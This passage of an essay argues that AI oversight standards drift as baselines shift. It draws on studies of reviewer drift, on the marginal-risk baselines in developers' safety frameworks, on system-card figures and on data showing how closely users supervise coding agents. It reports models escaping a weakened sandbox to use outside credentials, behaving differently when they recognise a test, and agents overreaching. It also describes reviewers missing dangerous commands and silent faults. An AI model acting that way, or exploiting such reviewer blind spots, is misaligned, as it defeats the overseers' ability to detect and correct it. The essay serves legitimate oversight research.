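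Correcting for drift in people's judgment also takes many reference ratings, as a smaller study shows. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 scientists at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, every scientist rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, which was repeated in the second round without warning. Between rounds, the researchers used the first ratings to improve how their system selected ideas. The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round on a ten-point scale, but the unchanged human idea scored 0.44 points higher. Correcting for this drift turned the AI ideas' apparent gain into a loss of 0.16 points.

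That result is weaker than the title suggests. The rise for the unchanged idea was not statistically significant, and the corrected figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.77 to +0.45. Individual ratings were so noisy that one scientist's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could confidently call the change real. Because each scientist had only one reference idea, the correction adds a lot of this noise to the corrected figure. The study is a good reason to include reference items, but it can't establish that the scientists' standards drifted or that the system failed to improve.

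Some judgments are more stable over time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were. Their ratings were highly consistent when they saw the same pair again after a substantial delay, with the order of the responses reversed. They had both texts in front of them, so the task was closer to a comparison than to a judgment of whether a text was good enough.

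In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked passages from research papers that they found annoying. One annotator marked 5.6 percent of items from 2026 papers in a first batch and 10.0 percent in a second batch on a different day, but the rate was flat within each batch. Because items from different groups of papers appeared in random order, this kind of shift affects all the groups alike and distorts comparisons between them less than it distorts the absolute rates.

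Chen and colleagues don't recommend removing every shift. If users now need more from AI, a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that, so they suggest publishing both the raw and the corrected figures. They also note that fixed pairs of prompts and answers would be stricter reference items than frozen models, which still receive new prompts. A frozen model could replace human judges, but model judges have faults too.

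### When examples become rare

The Arena results are consistent with people judging an answer against the quality they have become used to. Judgments can also depend on how often people see what they are looking for. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, blue dots became rare after the first 200 trials, and those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students who saw a constant mix kept judging the dots the same way.

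The effect persisted when the experimenters warned people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it. It also extended to other concepts. When threatening faces became rare, people were more likely to see fairly neutral ones as threatening. In another experiment, people acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

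A problem can also shrink without anyone noticing. If a developer eliminated most of the blatant overreach by its agents, reviewers might start objecting to milder cases and report about as much overreach as before.

Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two experiments that reproduced the shift with colours. In March 2026, a researcher wrote on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page, which lists studies in need of replication, that a student had failed to replicate the original dot experiment online, but gave no data. *Biased judgments of emotion are resistant to changes in the prevalence of anger* (McDonagh and Sweeny, 2025) reports that judgments of facial expressions did not adjust as angry faces became more or less common.

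The replication project Clearer Thinking repeated a version of the experiment in which young women judged whether bodies were overweight. It did not find the original effect among its 201 participants. However, the replicators had faithfully copied a design that included very few bodies in the ambiguous range where judgments were most likely to shift, so they don't regard their result as strong evidence against the effect.

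Feedback explains some of the variation. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) reduced the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent. When people received no feedback, they called more dots blue, as in the original study. When they were told after each answer whether it was right, they called fewer dots blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how rarely they say "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious. A large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, also found that people became more cautious with feedback. Without it, they widened the category only slightly, and the effect was not statistically significant.

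Reviewers of AI agents will usually lack such feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff checking identity documents, explains that this is common in real work because nobody would need a screener if the right answer for each document were already known. The dot experiments suggest that reviewers without feedback might count more things as overreach as it becomes rarer. But they may get lopsided feedback, since a false alarm soon annoys a user while harmless overreach that they let through attracts no attention, and this could make them more cautious about objecting.

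The range of examples also matters. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe later work by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to include more extreme examples. This is probably because people judge an ambiguous case by where it falls between the extremes they have seen. If agents overreached less often but far more drastically when they did, reviewers might not become stricter about the mild cases at all.

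### Criteria that change during grading

Reviewers may also change their standard within an hour because of the outputs they see. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shankar and colleagues, nine practitioners experienced with language models set up checks for an AI system that extracted the names of well-known people and organisations from tweets. They marked outputs with a thumbs up or down and could write their own criteria.

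The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they could discover their criteria only by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. Two of them at first failed any output in which an extracted item wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call such changes "criteria drift".

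For the shifting-baseline argument, this example is more worrying than Arena because two graders relaxed their rule when they found that a fault was common. The change may have been reasonable if the original rule was stricter than the job required. One of them also said twice that they had failed an output that did not seem bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. This kept the standard fixed but made the grades a worse guide to what that grader wanted.

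Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, since new outputs keep raising new questions. They compare the process to how courts work and to how teachers revise a marking scheme after reading more essays. A teacher can go back and mark the first essays again, and an overseer with stored transcripts can do the same. The study was small, and each session left at most 40 minutes for grading, so it provides little evidence about drift over years.

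*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, and it raises the question of whether this is true drift or a response to the particular outputs they saw. The answer affects what an overseer should do, because graders who are only responding to one model's quirks may return to their earlier standard when the model changes, while graders whose general idea of good work has changed will apply that new idea to the next model.

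### From pickier to more permissive

On Arena, people demanded more as AI improved. The worry about AI oversight is that people will tolerate more as AI becomes more autonomous. Both tendencies, though seemingly opposite, could come from people judging AI by what they are used to. The same answer would seem worse to people who have become used to better ones, and the same action would seem less bold once they are used to agents that act more boldly.

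| What people see | How an unchanged item then looks | Verdict on it |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers on Arena | Worse | Harsher |
| Fewer unethical proposals | Less ethical | Harsher |
| More blue dots | Less blue | Less often "blue" |
| Bolder AI agents | Tamer | More lenient, if the same mechanism applies |

The third row comes from another experiment by Levari and colleagues, who increased the share of blue dots instead of reducing it. People became less likely to call a given dot blue. This matches the argument that reviewers will stop calling mild cases overreach as overreach becomes common. But Levari and colleagues tested an increase only with dots, not with threatening faces or unethical proposals, and people may resist this shift more strongly when the judgment is moral.

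Chen and colleagues cite field evidence that standards can loosen. Filippas, Horton and Golden found that workers' average ratings on an online labour market rose sharply over time without a matching improvement in their work. People may have reasons to be kind to a worker that don't apply to a chatbot, so the cause could be different. The graders who relaxed their rule about proper nouns are a closer case, though there were only two of them.

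The closest evidence on autonomy is usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study which found that new users automatically approved all the agent's actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and that users allowed more autonomy as they gained experience. Users may have become more tolerant with familiarity, but they may equally have learned which tasks the agent could handle, or the product may have improved. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual, so they had partly replaced one way of supervising with another.

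None of these studies measures whether people come to accept AI agent actions they would once have rejected. A rise in approved sessions doesn't establish that people judge a given action differently, because the sessions themselves differ. A study would have to show reviewers the same recorded actions at intervals of months or years to measure that change.

A developer could do this with its existing reviewers. Suppose it mixes 1,000 recorded actions from 2026 into their ordinary work, and they object to 10 percent of them in 2026 but only 6 percent in 2028. The actions are the same, so the reviewers have become 4 points more lenient, with a margin of error of at most about 2.4 points if the verdicts are independent. If they object to 7 percent of a new model's actions in 2028, the figure adjusted to the 2026 standard is about 11 percent, and the apparent improvement on 2026's 10 percent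 disappears.

Such a test would show that tolerance had changed, but not why. To study judgments of quality, Chen and colleagues propose giving people stronger or weaker AI to work with and then having them all rate the same saved answers. An experimenter could do the same for autonomy by randomly assigning people to a bold or cautious agent for some weeks, then asking both groups which of a set of recorded actions went too far.

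## Which earlier point do developers compare a new model with?

Even reviewers whose standards never change need something to compare a new model with, and the developer usually chooses it. If the developer chooses the previous model, the third premise of the shifting-baseline argument is true. A company can also write a newer baseline into its own rules, which moves the baseline even though every record is intact and nobody has forgotten anything.

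### Marginal risk and its baselines

Developers often judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds relative to a chosen baseline. If *R* is the probability of some harm, then

marginal risk = *R*(with the new model) − *R*(baseline)

Total risk is measured without a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, lists several possible baselines, including a person without any AI model, the state of the world at an earlier date such as 2023, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

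Suppose the chance of a certain kind of serious cyberattack in a given year will be 3.2 percent once a new model is out.

| Baseline | Risk in the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 2.2 points |
| Only the AI of 2023 | 1.2% | 2.0 points |
| AI up to the company's previous model | 2.7% | 0.5 points |
| All current AI, including competitors' newest models | 3.1% | 0.1 points |

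The model and the danger are the same in every row. But a company that tolerates an increase of up to 1 point would reject the model if it used either of the first two baselines, and release it if it used either of the other two.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that it is often unclear which baseline a developer means. The baseline may exclude current AI, include the company's own systems, or include only its competitors' systems. The paper also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths.

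### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so a developer has little data for estimating their probability. But it can give the same task to people with and without the model and see how much further those with the model get. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about AI systems that replace an existing process. An organisation may never learn which of its past decisions were right, because the outcomes arrive late or not at all, but it can still compare the new system with the old process.

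Marginal risk also reflects what a decision changes. If a model refuses to explain something found in every university library, it improves safety very little and frustrates students. This reasoning works best for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. For a danger that AI creates, such as a system escaping human control, the risk without AI is zero, so marginal risk equals total risk.

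Comparing a system with its predecessor doesn't have to lower standards. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art. If regulators could measure risk perfectly, safety would never get worse under this rule. Standards can gradually fall only if each comparison allows a small increase in risk, or if the increases are too small to detect.

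### How safe steps can add up

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently state which type they used.

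They worry about a move to post-AI baselines. Once the new model in the example is out, the baseline for the next one is 3.2 percent, and another 0.1 percentage points again looks negligible. Each model may appear safe while the total risk grows until it is unacceptable. Small increases add up in the same way when a model oversteps a little more with each release, but here the increases from all developers are added together. If ten companies each add 0.1 points, the risk rises by a full point, though no single company's increase looks alarming.

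Developers also control the size of the steps. They could split a 0.5-point increase across five releases that add 0.1 points each. Anthropic published system cards, the reports on tests and risks that accompany its new models, on 9 June, 30 June, 24 July, 22 September and 9 November 2026. It has ordinary commercial reasons for releasing models often, but if a company tolerates a certain increase per release, it permits a larger increase per year when it releases more models.

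*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the image of the boiling frog to describe how people may not notice a gradual rise in risk if the baseline shifts as AI advances. The paper lists this as an open problem and deliberately proposes no solutions. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which type of baseline they are using, disclose more about the factors that contribute to risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer could follow the first recommendation by adding one sentence, but the last is much harder because no single company controls the aggregate risk.

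This argument is about what could happen and doesn't establish that total risk has risen. Defenders use AI too, so the risk of some kinds of attack might fall. A pre-AI baseline also has a practical weakness, because it will become more hypothetical every year. To measure it directly, a developer needs capable people who work without AI. By 2030 few programmers or biologists may remember how, so the baseline could itself suffer from generational amnesia. The performance of those who do remember may be a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do in 2022.

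### When a competitor sets the baseline

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework, a document that sets out how a developer will handle severe risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

Anthropic's provision for lowering safeguards in response to a competitor was among the clearest. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own because the extra risk it added "would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI allowed itself a similar adjustment on stricter conditions. It would have to confirm the situation rigorously, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announce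 the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

Google DeepMind wrote that it might adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with other available tools, which may include competitors' models, though Williams and colleagues are less certain about these two companies.

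Such clauses are understandable, because safeguards cost money, block some legitimate users, and may achieve little if an equally capable model is available without them. But a company can rely on this argument only if it knows that its competitor's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. Developers find it hard to judge capability even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

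The argument also assumes that a second unprotected model adds little danger. For misuse, this is true only if criminals know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by combining the two. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Harm to ordinary users, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of people exposed. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or almost 2 percent, so the second model nearly doubles the risk.

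Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They occasionally found such reasoning in research on viruses that several laboratories already hold, but regulators oversee that work strictly.

Standards could erode in two ways even if every assessment were accurate. One reckless company could trigger a sudden race to the bottom, or many companies could each make a small concession and lower standards gradually, which is the boiling-frog effect. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer keeps it above the least careful company, but still lets that company determine how far OpenAI's standards can fall. Williams and colleagues examine the wording of these clauses, not cases in which a company has used one, so they describe erosion that the rules would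 allow.

### One model, three figures

The choice of baseline can change how large an improvement looks, even when the developer publishes all the numbers. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In one test, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and counted the scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this happened in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

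The rate has fallen by more than nine tenths since Mythos 5, released in June, but has hardly changed since Opus 5.5, released in September. By the sample-size formula for reruns, a reviewer would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to detect a difference of 0.2 points reliably, but only about 20 to detect the difference from Mythos 5. The headlines reflected the comparison with Mythos 5. SecurityWeek's, for example, was *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). The headlines were accurate, but Opus 5.5 already had almost the same low rate seven weeks earlier.

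In this case the older baseline makes the new model look better, whereas under the shifting-baseline argument an older baseline should reveal a decline. An older baseline isn't always a stricter one. Mythos 5 may have been unusually prone to this behaviour, in which case 3.1 percent is partly a return to normal. To find out, someone would have to run the same test on models from before June.

Other comparisons from the system card for Mythos 5.2 are just as recent.

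| Measure | Mythos 5.2 | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | 3.1% | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5: 39% |
| Rediscovered known software vulnerabilities | 89.6% | Opus 5.5: 81.3% |
| Treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice | 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |
| Working days needed to reproduce a biology result without the model | 15 | Opus 5.5: 8.4 |

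The third row comes from cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), and the fourth from Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The oldest model in the table is Mythos 5. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) on 9 June, five months before Mythos 5.2 came out. Outside evaluators use recent baselines too. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers.

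Recent baselines make sense for customers deciding whether to upgrade, and a 2024 model would fail so many of today's tests completely that its score would be of little use for comparison. But recent baselines are less suitable for measuring how far a trait has moved over several years. Even within the table, the share of transcripts in which the model's recognition of a test affected a choice rose by 7 points since Opus 5.5 but by 11 since Opus 5, which is less than four months old.

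### Verdicts that refer to earlier verdicts

Anthropic's written conclusions about risk also often depend on earlier models. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, Anthropic said it had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, it wrote that its overall assessment "remains" that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. That matched its August risk report, but the July wording had been "very low". The documents may not rate quite the same thing, since the August report is broader in scope. Still, someone who read only the September card would not learn that the rating had got worse. Anthropic had, however, raised its estimate of the risk, which is the opposite of becoming complacent.

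In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic rated the alignment risk very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Readers can quote part of that sentence either to reassure or to criticize.

In biology, Anthropic does have a threshold, called CB-2, for models that could substantially help someone make a novel weapon. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of it, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. In September, it justified the same verdict on Opus 5.5 partly by noting that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept its predecessor below the threshold. The first of these reasons compares Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, and the second applies a fixed standard.

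In November, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions from a biology exercise without Claude Mythos 5.2. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Mowshowitz calls the results a modest improvement and adds, "The frog continues to boil." He agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably didn't cross the threshold, but wants Anthropic to explain what higher number would have done so. Without such a number, applying a fixed threshold may in practice mean judging whether the latest step was large. The baseline is also unclear, because people working "without Claude Mythos 5.2" could be using no AI or the next best model.

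Developers can also compare a new model with a trend. In June, Anthropic found the research capabilities of Mythos 5 to be "on the expected trendline of improvement". This is a sensible way to check for a sudden acceleration, but a model that improves as much as expected will pass even if that improvement is dangerous. If analysts keep refitting the trend to the newest models, a gradual acceleration will become part of what they expect. When METR investigated research at Anthropic, it avoided this problem by comparing the current pace with that of a fixed period that ended in October 2025.

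Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also cites experience with earlier models as the first of four reasons to think that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely in its current ones. NASA's engineers reasoned similarly when they took comfort from shuttle flights that had survived. The reasoning has some value, because models that a company trains in similar ways probably have similar faults. But it weakens as models change, and a series of small comparisons can hide how different the newest model is from those that provided the early evidence.

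### Anthropic's revised scaling policy

Anthropic has also changed its rules for acting on such verdicts. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied capability thresholds to safeguards. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. The 2023 policy measured risk against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models, so a reckless competitor would not make Anthropic's models look safer. The policy allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after Anthropic had consulted governments.

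In October 2024, Anthropic added the broader clause about competitors without equivalent safeguards. In Alaga and Chen's classification, this moved the policy from a pre-AI baseline towards a post-AI one. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it believes the whole industry should do.

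Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Supporters of the revision added that there was much less political will to slow AI down than they had hoped for in 2023, when they expected company policies to prepare the way for regulation.

Critics saw the revision as the failure of a whole strategy. For years, much of the AI safety community had worked on "if-then commitments", in which companies would promise in advance to stop if tests showed that a model was dangerous. The critics argued that the tests had not produced clear thresholds and the promise to stop was now gone, so people should have campaigned for regulation that slows development directly. Defenders answered that an immediate slowdown had even less political support, and that a pause in 2023 would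 have lost valuable safety research while preventing almost no risk.

Shifting baseline syndrome describes this case poorly because the syndrome consists in not knowing about earlier conditions, and here both sides knew exactly what the old standard had been. The change was public, people noticed it, and they could compare the texts. Williams and colleagues had earlier used the public versions to trace the competitor clause from 2023 to 2025, although their brief appeared a year after Anthropic introduced the broader wording. The August risk report begins with a list of changes to the policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

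However, knowing about the old standard did not restore it. Critics could quote the abandoned promise but had no power to enforce it, and Anthropic has assessed its later models under the new policy. Public version histories can keep people from losing track of a baseline, but a company can still openly replace it for disputed reasons.

A policy's version history also covers only changes to the rules, so it is unlikely to mention that a developer has dropped an old model from its comparisons. A reader has to compare the system cards to notice the omission.

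## Does anyone look at the records?

Old system cards help only the overseers who think to open them. Similarly, planners based conservation targets for the Dogger Bank on present-day data and did not use two centuries of fishing records.

### Two centuries of fishing records

The Dogger Bank is a sandbank of 17,600 square kilometres, about 100 kilometres off the north-east coast of England. In 2012, the Joint Nature Conservation Committee (JNCC), which advises the UK government, assessed the British part using data from the previous ten years and set objectives for restoring it to "favourable" condition. To judge whether management had worked, JNCC planned to compare the Bank with a forecast of its condition if the objectives were not met. This comparison can show that the Bank is in better condition than it might have been, but not how far it remains from its state before industrial fishing.

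For *Conservation targets in marine protected area management suffer from shifting baseline syndrome*, Plumeridge and Roberts (2017) searched Google Books and the parliamentary archives for "Dogger Bank" to find older evidence. They found government inquiries from 1866 to 1893 that recorded witnesses' testimony word for word. According to this testimony, a single vessel in 1840 could catch a ton of halibut on the Bank in a day. Between 2006 and 2009, the whole fleet landed an average of 2.1 tonnes a year, which the 1840 vessel could have caught in about two days. Cod landings fell from 5,287 tonnes in 1913 to an average of 114 tonnes a year, a drop of 98 percent.

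Landings are an imperfect measure of how many fish there are, partly because quotas now limit what boats may bring ashore. Some of the early witnesses had a motive to exaggerate, since they fished with lines and wanted Parliament to restrict the trawlers. But people in different places gave similar accounts without being able to confer. The size of the early decline is uncertain, though exaggeration could hardly explain the whole difference between two days and a year.

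The planners had reasons for overlooking this history, some better than others. An intergovernmental group working on fishing rules for the Bank said it knew too little about what condition to aim for and expected to learn this from new surveys, but those could describe only the present state. Thurstan and Klein (2016), in *Changing perceptions*, explain that people may regard historical data as biased, imprecise, incompatible with recent data series or redundant, and concede that this scepticism has some basis. The British objectives also concerned the sandbank as a habitat, so restoring the fish was largely outside their scope. The Marine Management Organisation, which regulates fishing there, has since consulted on new measures for the site, according to its *Dogger Bank SAC Decision Document*.

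People can also read a record and still miss the decline. In the 1860s, a witness told the first inquiry that line fishers who used to catch 1,000 haddock a day now caught 40 on the same ground. But the commissioners concluded that the supply of fish was not shrinking, because total landings were still rising. More and larger boats were fishing new parts of the Bank, which hid the fall in line fishers' catch for the same effort. An AI developer that counts incidents without adjusting for how much people use its models could make a similar mistake.

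### Weather that people stop mentioning

Temperature records are much more exact than fishermen's memories, and anyone can look them up. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) examines what people treat as normal weather even though they have these records. The study uses 2.18 billion tweets posted by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. It measures how remarkable people found the temperature by counting the tweets containing weather words in each county each week.

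Some counties had become much warmer than in 1981–1990 at certain times of year, while others had changed little or cooled. This let Moore and colleagues compare how much people tweeted about an unusual temperature where it was new and where it had been common for years. They adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, the season in each state and lasting differences between counties.

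In the coldest part of the year, people tweeted more about the weather when it was unusually cold. But after a county had experienced the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row, the extra tweets disappeared. Unusual heat stopped attracting comment even faster, although the estimates for heat were less precise. Moore and colleagues used the results for cold weather to estimate the baseline people were using. It consisted of temperatures from two to eight years earlier, and the years from two to four years back counted most:

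*B*(*y*) = *w*₂*T*(*y* − 2) + *w*₃*T*(*y* − 3) + … + *w*₈*T*(*y* − 8)

Here *B*(*y*) is the baseline in year *y*, *T* is the temperature in an earlier year, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose the temperature rises steadily by *r* degrees a year and the weighted average of the remembered years lies *L* years back. The current year will always seem *r* × *L* degrees warmer than the baseline, however long the warming has lasted. With a rise of 0.05 degrees a year and an average lag of four years, people perceive only 0.2 degrees of warming, even after fifty years, when the temperature has risen by 2.5 degrees. Similarly, a reviewer who remembers only the AI model from two releases ago will notice only the change since that release.

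People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for instance by buying better heating, and no longer minded the cold. To check this, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather, using two standard methods of scoring positive and negative language. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. This suggests that people had grown used to the conditions without suffering less from them.

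A tweet shows what someone thought worth saying, which is different from what they noticed or believed, and Twitter users don't represent the general public. The study covers less than three years of tweets, so it infers change over time by comparing places with different histories, much as the ecologists infer it by comparing age groups. The heat result uses only humid weeks, and when Moore and colleagues included dry weeks, the effect was smaller and much less certain. News coverage may have influenced what people discussed, although media organisations sent fewer than 5 percent of the tweets in a sample. The study also concerns only average temperatures, and people may find floods or wildfires harder to get used to.

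Climate scientists kept comparing thermometer readings with fixed periods in the past, so knowledge of how temperatures had changed was not lost when the public stopped remarking on unusual weather. A few specialists may similarly be enough to preserve an accurate account of how AI models have changed. Whether anyone acts on it may still depend on wider attention, and Moore and colleagues argue that short-lived attention gives governments fewer opportunities to act.

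### The same trend as yes or no

If exact records don't hold people's attention, presenting them differently might. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* by showing people the winter climate of a fictional town. Some saw a graph of temperatures, and others saw a chart of whether the local lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the correlations in the two datasets so that neither had a stronger trend.

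Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the yes-or-no lake data rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher than those who saw the temperature data, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.54. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the presentation made no difference. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's account of the work, reports that the lake group even thought the temperature had changed more. Experiments with real lake and temperature data gave consistent results.

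In follow-up experiments with 398 people, those who saw the yes-or-no data were more likely to report a sudden shift and agreed more closely on when it had happened. The researchers call this an "illusion" because the underlying trend was gradual. The yes-or-no format therefore draws attention to a real change partly by making it look sudden. The researchers mention that emotional connection and reduced mental effort may also contribute. The experiments measured how large people thought the impact was, so they can't show that anyone would do more about it.

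An AI developer could try something similar by reporting, for every release, whether the model deleted a file without permission in a fixed set of trials, alongside its average overreach score. The experiments didn't include charts about AI, so the size of any effect is unknown. The developer would also have to define what counts as a "yes", because people can generally agree on whether a lake has frozen but may disagree about whether a user implicitly gave permission.

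### How closely people watch AI agents

A coding agent shows users its commands and asks for permission as it works, so they don't have to search an archive. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Claude Code usage study mentioned earlier, found that the share of sessions in which users automatically approved everything roughly doubled, to over 40 percent, by their 750th session. New users interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and experienced users did so in about 9 percent.

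Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, but The Decoder considers the rise in interruptions small and says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". An experienced user's turn may also contain more actions, so a higher rate of interruption per turn could still mean fewer checks per action. The people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been unusually trusting from the start.

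Anthropic also examined tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command, in requests from other companies' software. It found some form of human involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. One reason Anthropic gives is that approving each step becomes harder as the number of steps grows.

There are too many records for people to review them all. The sample for that part of the study contained 998,481 tool calls, which Anthropic classified using its own model. A person spending ten seconds on each would need almost 350 eight-hour days. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than users can meaningfully review them while also trying to do their own work. It adds that prolonged use of automation weakens the skills reviewers need. It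 is a position paper that draws partly on research into older kinds of automation and on users' own reports.

Anthropic has since measured how well people review individual actions, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

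A reviewer can therefore read a transcript without noticing what is in it. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts a day and a reviewer reads 240 of them, spending two minutes on each. If one transcript in a thousand contains a dangerous action, the reviewer has about a 21 percent chance of reading at least one such transcript on a given day. If the reviewer recognises the danger only as often as the testers did, the chance of catching one falls to about 3 percent.

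The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for, and they worked in a test environment where a mistake would do them little harm, so they might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most permission requests with an automatic check. Still, its usage data give some reason to expect a similar problem outside the experiment. As of June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

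People can also check an agent's work and miss what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a fault that caused a visible failure, and sometimes a fault that the available checks didn't reveal. Participants readily found the visible faults but often missed the silent ones, and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, which could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. Reviewers may miss gradual changes in a model's behaviour for the same reasons if those changes cause no obvious failure.

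### Justified trust and inattention

Checking less can be sensible. If an action has a probability *p* of being harmful, a review would catch the harm with probability *d*, and the harm would cost *L*, then a review that costs *c* is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a mistake would cost 400 dollars, one action in a hundred is a mistake, and a review catches half of them. Reviewing an action is then worth 2 dollars on average, so a user should do it if the review takes 50 cents' worth of time. If a better agent makes only one mistake in a thousand actions, the review is worth 20 cents, which is less than the time it takes, and the user should stop. But if a mistake could destroy a database worth 100,000 dollars, reviewing the action is still worth 50 dollars. A user with justified trust would therefore stop checking trivial actions but keep checking dangerous ones.

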